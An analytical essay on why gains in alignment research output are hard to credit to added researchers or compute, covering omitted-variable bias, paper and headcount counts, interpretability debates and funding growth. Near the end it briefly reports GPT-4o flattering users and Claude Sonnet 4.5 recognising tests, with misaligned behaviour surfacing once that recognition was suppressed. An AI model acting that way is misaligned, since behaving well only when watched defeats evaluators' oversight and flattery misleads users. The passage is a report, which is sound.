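# Confounders in attributing alignment research progress to added researchers or compute

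## What does it mean to credit alignment progress to added researchers or compute?

Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. The UK government described this goal as making AI "behave as designed" in *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2025). The field includes new training methods; interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer; and scalable oversight, the search for ways people can supervise systems more capable than themselves.

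Lines of work like these are called research agendas. According to its *Methodology*, the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety sorts a year of published work into about 70 agendas for 2025. Its compilers group work by similar methods or aims, or sometimes just because the same people lead it, and they call the fit between agendas, papers and organisations messy. One agenda, *Pragmatic interpretability*, uses fairly light tools to look inside models for specific dangers, such as hidden goals, rather than trying to reverse-engineer the whole model. The compilers estimate its staffing at 30 to 60 full-time equivalents.

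Most counts of the field use the label "AI safety", which is broader than alignment. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, by Arb Research, uses it to cover technical work meant to prevent future AI systems from having large unintended harmful effects. This difference matters when counting researchers. *PSA*, a forum post by two people in AI safety who say neither of them works on alignment, warns that readers often assume a large part of the safety community works on alignment directly, when much of it contributes only indirectly.

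Research needs both people and compute, the computing power used to train, run and study models. Funders often pay for both together. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, which has awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, gives grants of £50,000 to £1 million and can add credits for cloud computing and paid access to commercial models. A team that wins such a grant may hire two people and triple its experiments in the same month. If its output then rises, the increase could equally be due to the new hires, the extra experiments or anything else that changed that year.

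### The counterfactual

The effect of added researchers is the difference between the progress the field made and the progress it would have made over the same years, with the same models and software, but without those researchers. The second amount is a counterfactual that nobody observed.

effect of the added input = actual progress − counterfactual progress

A simple before-and-after comparison uses the past as a stand-in for what would have happened without the added researchers or compute. This works only if nothing else important changed in between. But in alignment research, companies also released open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and inspect, programmers shared better research software, and AI coding assistants went from novelties to everyday tools. With these tools, a researcher would get more done in 2026 than in 2020, even with no new colleagues.

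Analysts can count research output, such as papers, but a field can produce plenty of output while making little progress on the problem itself. The model below uses output because that is what the data contain.

### What a missing variable does to the estimate

Let Y stand for output, L for headcount, C for compute and T for the quality of the models and tools that researchers work with. A simple model of how they combine is

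ln Y = β ln L + κ ln C + γ ln T + ε

where ln is the natural logarithm and ε covers luck and everything else. Logarithms turn the coefficients into elasticities: β is the percentage rise in output that follows from one per cent more researchers when compute and tools stay as they are. κ and γ do the same job for compute and tools.

Headcount is hard enough to measure, but the quality of tools is worse, so suppose an analyst leaves T out. She fits the equation to the data by regression, the standard method for finding the coefficients that match the observations best, and she has good figures for compute, so she can hold C fixed. Tools improved while the field was hiring, and with C fixed the relation between the two was

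ln T = constant + δ ln L + u

with u for the part of tool quality that has nothing to do with headcount. δ carries no claim about cause. It just records how much ln T went up for each unit that ln L went up. Put this into the first equation and collect the terms in ln L:

ln Y = constant + (β + γδ) ln L + κ ln C + (γu + ε)

So her estimate of the effect of researchers is β + γδ. The extra γδ is the contribution of better tools, which she has credited to the added researchers. Peng Ding proves the general formula in *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024). Statisticians call it Cochran's formula, and econometricians call it the omitted-variable bias formula.

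Here are some numbers, all invented. Let β = 0.4, γ = 0.8 and δ = 1.5. The regression then gives 0.4 + 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.6, four times the true value. (A β of 0.4 is at least not outlandish. Economists' estimates of the comparable figure for research in other fields, many of them from patent data, run from about 0.1 to 0.85 in the table in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022). None of them concerns alignment.)

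Suppose the field publishes 100 papers a year, then doubles its headcount while compute stays level and tools improve by a factor of 2 to the power 1.5, or about 2.8. With these elasticities, output rises to 303 papers a year. With the better tools but no new hires, it would have risen to 230. The hires therefore account for 73 of the 203 additional papers, but a before-and-after comparison would attribute all 203 to them.

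If the same people had joined but the tools had not improved, output would have risen from 100 to 132 papers, a gain of 32. Better tools alone would have added 130. Those gains total 162, but the actual gain was 203, so 41 papers depended on having both more people and better tools. A model like this one therefore gives no single answer for the researchers' share of the growth, though it does give one for how many papers would be missing without the hires, provided the tools are the same in both cases.

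Even without good data on T, an analyst can often work out the direction of the bias from omitting it. *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (2026) describes the common practice of "signing the bias" by reasoning about whether the omitted factor raises the outcome and whether it rises with the input under study. Better tools raise output, and tools have improved as headcount has grown, so omitting them should make researchers look more productive than they are. If a funder had hired mainly into the agendas with the worst tools, δ could be negative, and the omission would then make researchers look less productive than they are.

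She can also ask how much confounding it would take to overturn the result, an approach that goes back to work by Cornfield and colleagues in 1959. To explain away the whole 1.6, γδ would have to equal 1.6. With γ at 0.8, tools would have to improve by two per cent for each one per cent rise in headcount, and people can debate whether that is plausible for these years. Tool quality has no natural unit, but this hardly matters for the bias, because stretching the scale of ln T shrinks γ by the same factor that it increases δ, so their product doesn't change.

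All of this applies to compute as well. Regress output on compute, leave out tools, and κ picks up the same kind of surplus.

### Confounders, mediators and survivors

The formula gives the difference between two regressions. Whether that difference is an error depends on why T and L moved together, which we can't learn from the regression output.

Suppose a company outside the field releases a free software library for looking inside models in the same year that safety organisations happen to double their hiring. The company would have released the library anyway. The library is a confounder because it affects research output and its release coincides with the rise in headcount, so the added researchers get credit for its effect. An analyst should subtract that effect when estimating what the added researchers contributed.

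Now suppose that a foundation's grant paid for the library. The grantee hired an engineer to write it, and forty other teams now use it. The library is a mediator, something through which the money had its effect. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, treats such a path as part of the total effect, which is why a mediator does not count as a confounder. An evaluator who subtracts the library's contribution before judging the grant leaves out most of the grant's effect.

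With the invented numbers, and if grants paid for all of the improvement in tools, 0.4 would be the correct estimate for added researchers alone and 1.6 the correct estimate for hiring and tool-building together. Ding shows that the formula econometricians use for omitted-variable bias is the same one social scientists use to split an effect into a direct part and a part that runs through a mediator. The arithmetic is identical in both uses, so an analyst has to know from other sources who paid for the tools and whether they would have existed anyway.

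In practice, a grant will often deserve only partial credit. If it produced a library one year before industry would have written it, the grant deserves credit for one year of the library's benefits.

Selection effects come from the choice of cases, so they can bias a study even if it measures every input perfectly. Suppose twenty teams of equal output all double their headcount. Ten then double their output, while the other ten fall apart and publish nothing further, so total output is unchanged. An analyst who samples only the teams that still exist sees that they all doubled their output, and she concludes that hiring is very effective.

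Relying on lists of active work can introduce survivorship bias. The Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety moves agendas known to be inactive into a section called the "Graveyard", so they stay visible, which is more than many surveys do. A study that used only the active entries would still leave those agendas out.

The bias can also make an input look *less* useful than it is. Suppose a team survives if it has either generous funding or an unusually good idea. Among the survivors, the poorly funded teams will have unusually good ideas, so money will seem to do little for the quality of work. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* gives a hospital example: if either of two unrelated diseases is enough to get a patient admitted, then inpatients with one disease are less likely to have the other. *Applying causal inference to inform early-childhood policy from administrative data* (2023) warns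 more generally that restricting the data to part of a population amounts to adjusting for whatever determined who was included. This adjustment happens when someone compiles the list, even if the analysis doesn't explicitly include it.

### Why one history is not enough

Measuring a missing variable may not be enough to isolate its effect. Even with perfect yearly figures for headcount, compute and tools across the whole field, a researcher could not tell how much each contributed to alignment progress if all three rose together at steady rates.

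Suppose ln L rises by 0.2 a year, ln C by 0.5, ln T by 0.3 and ln Y by 0.42. The table gives three accounts of how research works. All the numbers are again invented.

| Account | β (researchers) | κ (compute) | γ (tools) | Yearly rise in ln Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly tools | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.08 + 0.10 + 0.24 = 0.42 |
| Mostly researchers | 1.6 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.32 + 0.10 + 0 = 0.42 |
| Only compute | 0 | 0.84 | 0 | 0 + 0.42 + 0 = 0.42 |

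Each explanation fits every year's data exactly, but they imply very different results if a funder doubled the number of researchers. Ten more years of the same steady growth would not show which is right, because each year gives the same equation in three unknowns.

It would be easier to separate the effects of researchers, compute and tools with data from a year in which these inputs did not rise together. The reason follows from the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem, which *Linear Model and Extensions* sets out. The coefficient on headcount in the full regression equals the one an analyst would get by first removing from headcount everything that compute and tools can predict, and then using only the remainder. When the inputs rise together, almost nothing remains, so a small change in hiring or a counting error in one year determines the estimate. One of the book's exercises shows that when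 two inputs rise together, the errors in their coefficients tend to run in opposite directions. A study that overstates what researchers contributed will therefore tend to understate what compute contributed.

Economists who study research have faced this problem for some time. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) surveys methods for estimating how research effort turns into new ideas, and applies them to chess engines, other software and the productivity of the US economy. The first source of error it lists is missing factors. In one of its examples, which is very close to the alignment case, an analyst relates software progress to the number of researchers but leaves out the simultaneous growth in computing power for experiments.

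They also point out that counting researchers narrowly or broadly makes a large difference in a young field, because a narrow count starts from a low base and can grow much faster. Alignment has this problem with its two labels. If output grows by 30 per cent a year, the estimated return per researcher is half as large with a headcount growing at 60 per cent as with one growing at 30 per cent.

Their most discouraging finding is that often no available measure of research input fits the data better than the assumption that input has no effect, which is the least a useful measure should do. Chess also has the advantage that anyone can check the number for a program's strength by playing games. There is no such number for the alignment field as a whole, so there is little reason to expect its yearly totals to do better.

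### Do alignment researchers "stack"?

So β is hard to estimate. People who work in the field nevertheless hold strong and opposite views about it.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a post on the Anthropic alignment team's blog, that alignment progress is "bottlenecked by human researchers" because they have far more promising directions than people to pursue them. Each hour a researcher spends on a well-specified problem is an hour not spent on vaguer and riskier ones, where human judgment matters most. In the model's terms, β is large, at least for people good enough to do the work.

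This testimony deserves some weight because it comes from people well placed to know their own backlog. But most research groups have a long list of untried ideas, and its length doesn't show how much the next idea is worth. The claim may also soon be out of date. Wen and colleagues built AI agents to take over part of the work, reported that the agents beat human researchers on one training problem, and concluded that the bottleneck is moving from having and testing ideas to designing good measures of success. If compute can do a researcher's job, L and C are no longer separate inputs, and the equation above needs rewriting.

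Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thinks that alignment researchers do not "stack". Researchers stack if a team four times as large finishes in about a quarter of the time. Instead, he sees talented newcomers set off in new directions without speeding up anyone else. He does not consider this a failing, because he thinks new sciences often grow that way, and he allows that assistants and a like-minded collaborator might roughly double a leading researcher's speed. But he has tried several ways of getting capable people to lead research in one shared direction, and says that none of them worked.

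This rests on a distinction between parallel work, which many people can do at once, and serial work, in which each step has to wait for the one before. In one of his examples, alignment needs 1,000 person-years of work. 900 of those come in five-year pieces that people can do side by side, and the other 100 come in four 25-year pieces, none of which can be sped up.

In this example, 40 people can finish everything in 25 years if four take the long pieces and the other 36 work through five short pieces each. With 184 people, the short pieces are all done after five years, but the long ones take another twenty. At year five, the large field has completed 920 person-years of work and the small field 200. Anyone counting output would say that the extra researchers had multiplied progress by 4.6, even though both fields reach the solution in year 25.

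The usual reply is that more people search more directions. Woods and Ace, who favour bringing new people into the field, hope that one of them might be just a year away from the crucial insight, though a commenter under their post disputes that progress tracks the number of people in a field at all. The basic mathematics behind the reply is sound. Soares imagines that every leading researcher's approach would succeed after exactly 30 years, in which case a second or a hundredth researcher changes nothing. But if 30 years is only the average, and each approach has the same chance of succeeding in every year until it does, then n people working independently reach the first success after 30/n years on average. Ten people who never speak to each other would take three years on average, the same as if their work stacked perfectly.

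The search argument holds even if some approaches fail. If each direction has a two per cent chance of being right, ten directions give an 18 per cent chance that at least one is, and fifty give 64 per cent. Dead ends also have some value, since later researchers can read about them and start somewhere better.

How much added researchers speed up progress depends on the shortest time in which a correct approach could pay off. Suppose every path needs ten years of groundwork, followed by a wait that averages twenty. With n researchers on separate paths, the expected time to the first success is 10 + 20/n years, which is thirty years for one researcher, fifteen for four and eleven for twenty. The first few additions therefore help much more than later ones. Both sides can be right about fields of different sizes, and their real disagreement is over the length of the groundwork, which nobody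 has measured. It probably varies by agenda. Soares himself expects work close to observing how present-day models behave to be fairly easy to divide among researchers, unlike work that waits on new theoretical concepts. Any single β for alignment research is an average over both kinds of work and will change as the mix changes.

Other sciences offer a rough guide. Economists often write the growth of knowledge as

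growth rate of A = θ A^(−b) I^λ

where A is the stock of ideas, I is research effort, b describes how much harder new ideas get as old ones pile up, and θ is a constant. The exponent λ is the one that bears on stacking. At λ = 1, doubling the effort doubles the rate of discovery; below 1, researchers get in each other's way, which economists call "stepping on toes". Erdil and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Sequeira and Neves that found fairly strong diminishing returns of this kind. Those estimates come from research and development at large, most of it in mature fields. A young field spread over some 70 agendas may have more room before the toes start to hurt, though the same scatter is what leads Soares to doubt that its people are working on one job at all.

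## What do counts of papers and researchers show?

To estimate what added researchers contributed, an analyst needs at least counts of output and of researchers. The best available figures cover AI safety, which is broader than alignment, so what follows is about safety research unless otherwise noted.

### Papers

A classification released in 2026 covers all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 by ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine-learning conferences. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, used each paper's title and abstract to assign it to one of four classes: AI safety, meaning misalignment and the dangers of the most capable models; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; or general work on capabilities. The model put 2,328 papers, 4.2 per cent of the total, under safety.

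| Conference year | Papers on safety | Safety as a share of the total | Total accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 26 | 0.7% | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 31 | 0.7% | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 48 | 1.0% | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% | 12,249 |
| 2026 (ICLR and ICML only) | 999 | 8.3% | 11,979 |

Acceptance rates stayed between 20 and 30 per cent throughout, so easier admission can explain little of the rise.

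The compilers warn that their counts leave out rejected papers, workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts, where much safety research appears, and that the line between safety and neighbouring areas is fuzzy. They did not score the papers by relevance to the gravest risks, because they found that language models judged this poorly and people were sometimes inconsistent. They present the data as showing how far safety has entered mainstream AI research, which is narrower than the safety field's whole output.

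Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, gives larger totals of 34 safety papers in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025. Silva argues that safety research ignores harm to Black communities, and counted safety papers to test that claim. The totals come from a set of 69,290 papers from ten venues: the same three conferences, a fourth general one, three on language processing and three on AI ethics.

Most of the difference between the two safety counts in 2025 comes from the number of papers each project started with. The ten venues accepted 20,160 papers that year, 1.65 times as many as the three conferences, and their safety total is 1.72 times as large. Safety papers made up 6.4 per cent of accepted papers at the ten venues and 6.1 per cent at the three conferences. In 2020 the shares were 0.5 and 0.7 per cent, so the ten-venue share started lower and grew faster. Silva also filtered the papers a second time.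 The first pass deliberately kept doubtful papers, and the second, with longer instructions, dropped those that treated safety as a side note, which cut the safety papers from 3,172 to 2,182.

The close match in 2025 is weaker confirmation than it looks, because both projects used DeepSeek models, worked from titles and abstracts, and sorted papers into almost the same four classes. They were also classifying largely the same papers from the three conferences they shared. Silva reran samples with Gemma, a model from a different family. Gemma and the DeepSeek model agreed 98 per cent of the time on whether a paper belonged under ethics or safety. They agreed only 85 per cent of the time on whether that concern was central enough to keep the paper, and much of that agreement would be expected by chance.

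### Researchers

Counts of researchers are rougher than counts of papers. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022) put technical AI safety at about 300 full-time equivalents. Its 2025 update raised this to about 600, with another 500 in policy and other non-technical work. The estimates come from listing organisations, looking at their team pages and publications, and making an informed guess for each.

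Counts for individual organisations can be quite inaccurate. In the discussion under the 2022 post, the author cut the figure for Epoch, a research organisation, from ten people to four. The update lists ten people at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, but a reader from the center thought 18 was closer. Neither estimate includes people who work on safety full time at a university or company that does not describe itself as working on safety, and readers pointed out that many Chinese groups were missing.

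There seems to be no comparable headcount for 2026. A spring 2026 review of the field's hiring needs listed a reliable headcount among the figures its author most wanted published. The author also expected research fellowships to turn out 2,000 to 2,500 people that year, more than three times the field's entire technical staff in 2025. Many fellows write papers, but their fellowships last only months and some leave the field, so it's hard to say how many full-time researchers they amount to.

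### The naive elasticity

Between 2022 and 2025 the three conferences went from 48 safety papers to 744, a 15.5-fold rise, while the estimated technical staff doubled. The elasticity is the ratio of the two growth figures in logarithms:

ln(744/48) ÷ ln(600/300) = 2.74 ÷ 0.69 ≈ 4.0

Taken at face value, one per cent more researchers brings four per cent more papers.

The three conferences accepted 2.45 times as many papers overall in 2025 as in 2022, so an analyst might prefer to use safety's share of them, which rose 6.3-fold. The elasticity is then 1.84 ÷ 0.69, or about 2.7. Using the share removes the effect of factors that increased paper counts across machine learning, such as cheaper compute and more authors, but not of factors that favoured safety papers in particular.

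Both numbers are too high to be believable returns to headcount, and they are far above the economists' range for other fields, which tops out at about 0.85. An elasticity of 4 would mean that doubling the staff made each researcher about eight times as productive. The two counts imply one accepted paper for every six years of staff time in 2022 and one for every ten months in 2025. Better tools might explain some of that increase, but having more colleagues would not.

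Suppose instead that the newcomers were as productive as the existing researchers, which is a generous assumption by the standards of other sciences. Doubling the staff would then have doubled the papers, from 48 to 96. The conferences accepted 744, so something other than added staff would have to explain the remaining 648.

The timing doesn't match either. On a log scale, nearly half of the growth came between 2023 and 2024, when safety papers rose from 101 to 370 as researchers turned to large language models. The headcount has no such jump, and steady growth of 21 per cent a year fits it well.

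Even the doubling is uncertain, because the 300 and the 600 come from different lists. The 2025 list is longer, and organisations on it that already existed in 2022 account for about 400 of its people. If the field had 400 researchers in 2022, headcount grew by only about half, and the elasticity rises above 6. The 400 overstates the size of the early field, because it assumes every organisation had its 2025 staff from the day it opened. Still, an estimate that moves from 4 to 6 when the list of organisations gets longer is not very stable.

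### Who wrote the papers?

The main problem is that the paper counts and the headcount cover different groups of people. The three-conference count included a search of the papers' full texts for the names of known safety organisations, fellowships and funders, as affiliations or in the acknowledgements. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had such a tie. In 2026, 150 of the 954 safety papers whose text could be retrieved did, or 16 per cent. The search missed an estimated tenth or so of affiliations, which would hardly change the result. Most people who now write safety papers therefore probably work outside the organisations in the headcount.

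So the elasticity of 4 divides the growth in papers from a large, loosely connected group by the growth in headcount of a small one. If a thousand computer scientists at ordinary university departments each took up a safety topic, the number of papers would rise sharply but the headcount would not change, and the few hundred people on the list would appear to have become much more productive.

Restricting the count to papers with a tie helps somewhat. At most 48 papers had one in 2022, since that was the full count, and at least 150 did in 2026, so such papers at least tripled in four years. If headcount kept growing after 2025 at the pace of the previous three years, it would have reached about 750 in 2026, two and a half times its 2022 level. That gives an elasticity of at least 1.2. The true figure is probably higher, because fewer than 48 papers likely had a tie in 2022 and the 2026 count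 excludes NeurIPS. So even in the dedicated part of the field, the number of papers seems to have grown faster than headcount. But a tie can be as slight as thanking a funder, and Open Philanthropy alone gets credit in 120 papers across the whole period, so the headcount still leaves out many of the people who wrote these papers.

Counting everyone who writes a safety paper as a safety researcher would avoid the mismatch but make the comparison circular. People would enter the headcount by publishing, so headcount and papers would rise together whatever the true return to adding researchers. If the average number of papers per author stayed constant, the estimated elasticity of papers with respect to headcount would be exactly one.

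Dedicated researchers also contribute to some of the outsiders' papers, because staff at safety organisations supervise students, publish methods and propose problems that others take up. Google DeepMind appears on 107 papers in the three-conference count, but the compilers credit it with leading only 42, and much of the rest is joint work with people elsewhere. An outsider's paper belongs in the estimate if a safety researcher's work drew the outsider in, but not if the outsider came because chatbots had become the most interesting topic in computer science. The counts include both kinds of paper without separating them.

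### Relabelled, delayed and unpublished work

Some of the growth may be similar work counted under a new name. This can happen unintentionally under one of Silva's rules for borderline cases, which counts a paper on fooling an image classifier as reliability research but a paper on fooling a chatbot as safety research. Someone who wrote the first kind of paper in 2020 and the second in 2025 would enter the safety count without anyone being hired. The later paper may well be more useful for safety, but that gain wouldn't come from adding researchers.

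The count of safety papers depends heavily on how safety is defined. An earlier classification by Roytburg and Miller included robustness and the handling of uncertainty. Of 1,882 matched papers that they had labelled safety, Silva's first pass gave only 27 per cent the same label and put most of the others under reliability or general machine learning.

Authors can also get a paper counted as safety research by rewriting its abstract. Silva's second test, which rates how central safety is to each paper, partly guards against this. The share of papers that passed the first test is 1.5 to 2 percentage points above the share that passed both in every year, and Silva takes this steady gap as evidence that a loose screen did not create the trend. That is fair in percentage points, but the two shares grew by very different proportions. The stricter share rose 13-fold between 2020 and 2025, from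 0.5 to 6.4 per cent. Adding 1.5 to 2 points to both figures puts the looser share at somewhat over 2 per cent in 2020 and about 8 per cent in 2025, which is only a three- to four-fold rise.

In 2020, most of the papers that touched on safety treated it as a side issue, and by 2025 most made it a main aim. Some researchers will have changed what they work on and others only how they introduce it, but titles and abstracts look much the same in both cases.

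Publication delays matter less for comparisons over a whole period than for year-by-year ones. A paper at a 2025 conference reports work from that year or the one before, so it should be matched with an earlier headcount. But if headcount grows by the same percentage every year, moving both the start and end of the period back a year leaves the ratio of final to initial headcount unchanged. In a year-by-year comparison, a wrong guess about the lag would credit the 2024 jump to the wrong year's hiring.

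Unpublished research is harder to account for. AI control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it is working against its users, accounts for nine papers in eight years at the three conferences. The 2025 headcount lists AI control as the field of about ten people at Redwood Research alone, so most of their work evidently goes elsewhere. The blog post by Wen and colleagues would likewise be left out of the count unless it also appeared at a conference.

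The growth rates would still hold if the proportion of work outside the conferences stayed constant, but there is no particular reason to think it did. The count rises when a group that used to write forum posts starts submitting to NeurIPS, even if it does no more research than before, and falls when a company stops publishing but continues its research.

### Did more papers mean more progress?

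Even if an analyst fixed all of these problems and knew exactly how many papers the added researchers wrote, she still wouldn't know how far they had advanced alignment. Safety researchers disagree about how far interpretability research has advanced it, though interpretability is the largest topic in both counts, with 657 papers at the three conferences. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch that tries to work out the computations inside a model. According to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind about the field in 2025, it grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. The blog Astral Codex Ten puts the money that went into it at tens of millions of dollars.

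*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that Nanda's team at Google DeepMind has given up trying to fully reverse-engineer models, partly because it was disappointed with what such work had achieved, including its own. Much of the team's effort in 2024 went into sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that split a model's internal activity into many separate features, each of which should ideally correspond to one recognisable idea. The team judged its progress by how accurately the features could rebuild the original activity and how few of them it took. Scores improved, but nobody could say how much a somewhat smaller error mattered.

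The researchers learned more from practical tests. They had predicted that a classifier built on these features would hold up better on unfamiliar data, but it mostly didn't. Attempts to make models forget particular knowledge went similarly badly. The method was good at finding things nobody had thought to look for. The team concluded that it was useful, but not useful enough to justify the amount of research devoted to it. Throughout this time, a count of papers would have shown the field thriving, because conferences accept papers that report better scores on the usual measure. By Silva's count, 94 per cent of safety papers rely on automated metrics.

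AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* argues that more than a decade of effort counts against the whole project of explaining a model's behaviour through its neurons and circuits. By contrast, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argues in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that recent advances have made it possible for interpretability to succeed in time.

Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, offers a more detailed defence. He cites analyses that led to better models. For example, a 2013 method helped produce a record-setting image classifier, and the discovery of "induction heads", a mechanism by which language models continue patterns, later inspired new model designs. He also notes that most people once considered neural networks a dead end. But he concedes that he has no success story for safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o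 began flattering its users to an absurd degree, people noticed from its behaviour and fixed it through further training and new instructions, and as far as the public knows, nobody needed to look inside the model.

A better candidate came soon afterwards. Anthropic found no misaligned behaviour in its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 with its usual tests, because the model had become good at recognising tests. When interpretability researchers found a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponded to this recognition and subtracted it, misaligned behaviour appeared in roughly 8 per cent of cases. Google DeepMind reasonably treats this as a real contribution to safety. But the best tool was a simple one that the researchers derived from a single pair of contrasting prompts. Sparse autoencoders, despite the many papers about them, did no better. The example is therefore stronger evidence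 for the value of people skilled at working inside models than for the value of the field's published output.

Some critics accept all these achievements and still think the field would have been better off without them. Under a post by Dan Braun praising people for taking risks on ambitious safety research, one commenter said mechanistic interpretability had probably been bad for AI safety overall, because of what the people working on it could have done instead. Braun replied that some of it was among the ambitious work he valued most, but he classed minor improvements to sparse autoencoders as incremental research. He and the commenter can both think little of the average paper and still disagree about how much a few good ones are worth, and about what several hundred capable people would otherwise have worked on. A list of discoveries like Potts's can't settle the second question, which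 depends on a counterfactual.

Disputes like this would be easier to settle if researchers routinely checked each other's results. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim, though nine seriously discussed their own limitations. With so small a sample, the true share of papers citing such checks could be as high as 28 per cent, and only one person did the coding. The test is also harsh on new papers, which can hardly cite replications that nobody has had time to do. A fairer test would check after a few years which of the same papers' claims other groups had tried to reproduce, and how many had held up.

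## Why does funding rise when models and tools improve?

Much of the money for hiring alignment researchers came because AI had improved, so more years of data will probably show staff numbers and tool quality still rising together. If the two had risen in the same years only by coincidence, they would eventually diverge.

### Better models persuade funders

The largest funder of AI safety is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people for the field) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected to pass $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone.

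The head of this grantmaking now expects transformative AI sooner than before, citing rapid progress in capabilities, AI companies' revenue growth, daily use of AI at work, and the rise of agentic coding, in which an AI system writes, runs and corrects programs with little help. Alignment researchers use the same coding agents to run experiments, which probably raises their output too. Anyone who simply compares funding with output will attribute the agents' contribution to the funding.

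Better models also change what funders think research can achieve. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger writes that by early 2025 more capable AI was making experimental safety work more tractable, and that the field was short of money and people rather than useful ways to do research. The organisation issued a detailed call for proposals, and its giving to technical safety rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025.

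A funder who hires because each researcher can now do more is responding to γ ln T, the term the analyst left out of her regression. This is worse for her than a funder who acts out of fear, who would hire more people even if research had become no easier. Economists who study factories have the same problem. Managers hire more workers when they notice that productivity is rising, and the estimated effect of the added workers then includes that rise.

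Both of these documents double as job advertisements, and urgency helps recruitment, so their reasons deserve some suspicion. Still, Berger admits that he spent years half expecting AI progress to slow, and that people with shorter timelines predicted better than he did. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for proposals, *A Call for AI Safety Research*, had already made the same case, opening with the prediction that the year would bring the most capable AI system in history. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* likewise justifies a $7.5 million gift to the Alignment Project by saying that research needs to keep pace with more capable systems.

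Some of the growth in funding comes from changes in how grants are made. Peter Favaloro, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), wrote in a forum comment that a shortage of grantmakers had held back its technical safety giving, and that he and his colleagues had found surprisingly few excellent projects ready to fund. The organisation has since simplified its approvals, so that a typical grant needs only one active sign-off besides the main investigator's. Changes like this can raise funding without improving researchers' code, so an analyst would want to know how much of the increase they explain. However, the organisation sped up partly because it expected powerful AI soon, so the effect of simpler approvals can't be cleanly separated from that of AI progress.

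Funding for technical safety rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, a factor of 3.4. With security and fieldbuilding included, it rose from $168 million to $351 million, a factor of 2.1. Comparing the narrower 2024 figure with the broader 2025 one would wrongly suggest nearly eightfold growth. These totals also don't measure how many people the money supports. Coefficient Giving encourages its grantees to consider higher salaries because they compete for staff with AI companies that can pay millions of dollars a year, so some of the new money pays the same researchers more.

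### Better models make donors richer

Many of the field's likely future donors own shares in AI companies. *The third wave of American philanthropy* (Ransohoff, 2026) noted that the OpenAI Foundation held 26 per cent of OpenAI, a stake then worth about $220 billion, and that Anthropic's seven founders had pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. When investors value these companies more highly, a pledge of a fixed share of that wealth is worth more.

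In January 2026, Fortune (2026) reported talks that would value Anthropic at $350 billion, up from $183 billion. By June the company had filed to list its shares at $965 billion, according to *OpenAI files confidentially for IPO as AI rivals race to list* (Dina, 2026). It went public in November at about $1.5 trillion, roughly eight times its value at the start of the year. Anthropic earns its money from Claude, a model that many alignment researchers also work with.

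In Smith's (2026) interview, *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Berger said the new donors would give away something like $40 billion a year if both companies went public and the donors spent 10 per cent of their assets annually. This follows from Ransohoff's estimate of $370 billion in new charitable assets. The $40 billion covers every cause, from global health to animal welfare, and nobody knows what share AI safety would get. Five per cent would be $2 billion a year, about twice what Coefficient expected to commit in 2026.

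Only half of Berger's condition has been met. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that OpenAI has postponed its listing to the first half of 2027 and lowered its target valuation from at least $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion after investors showed less interest than it had hoped for.

Anthropic's first days on the market show how directly the giving depends on the share price. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) starts from an estimate of $156 billion for the company's charitable fund, its employees' pledges and its matching of those pledges, at about $95 a share. Two trading days later the shares closed at $87.64, which reduced the total to $144 billion. These figures exclude the founders' pledge, which isn't legally binding. The fund could also grow faster than the share price. It holds 5 per cent of the company, and the board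 may add another 2 per cent for each 50 per cent rise in the company's value above a baseline. If the board did so after one such rise, the fund would hold 7 per cent of a company worth 50 per cent more, and its value would slightly more than double.

Hardly any of this money has reached researchers yet. As Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, reports, many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Estimates from mid-2026, many of them best guesses from public information, give a better idea of who was paying for AI safety work:

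| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |

(Coefficient's 2025 figure differs from its own $351 million because it adds up the public grants from two of its funds.)

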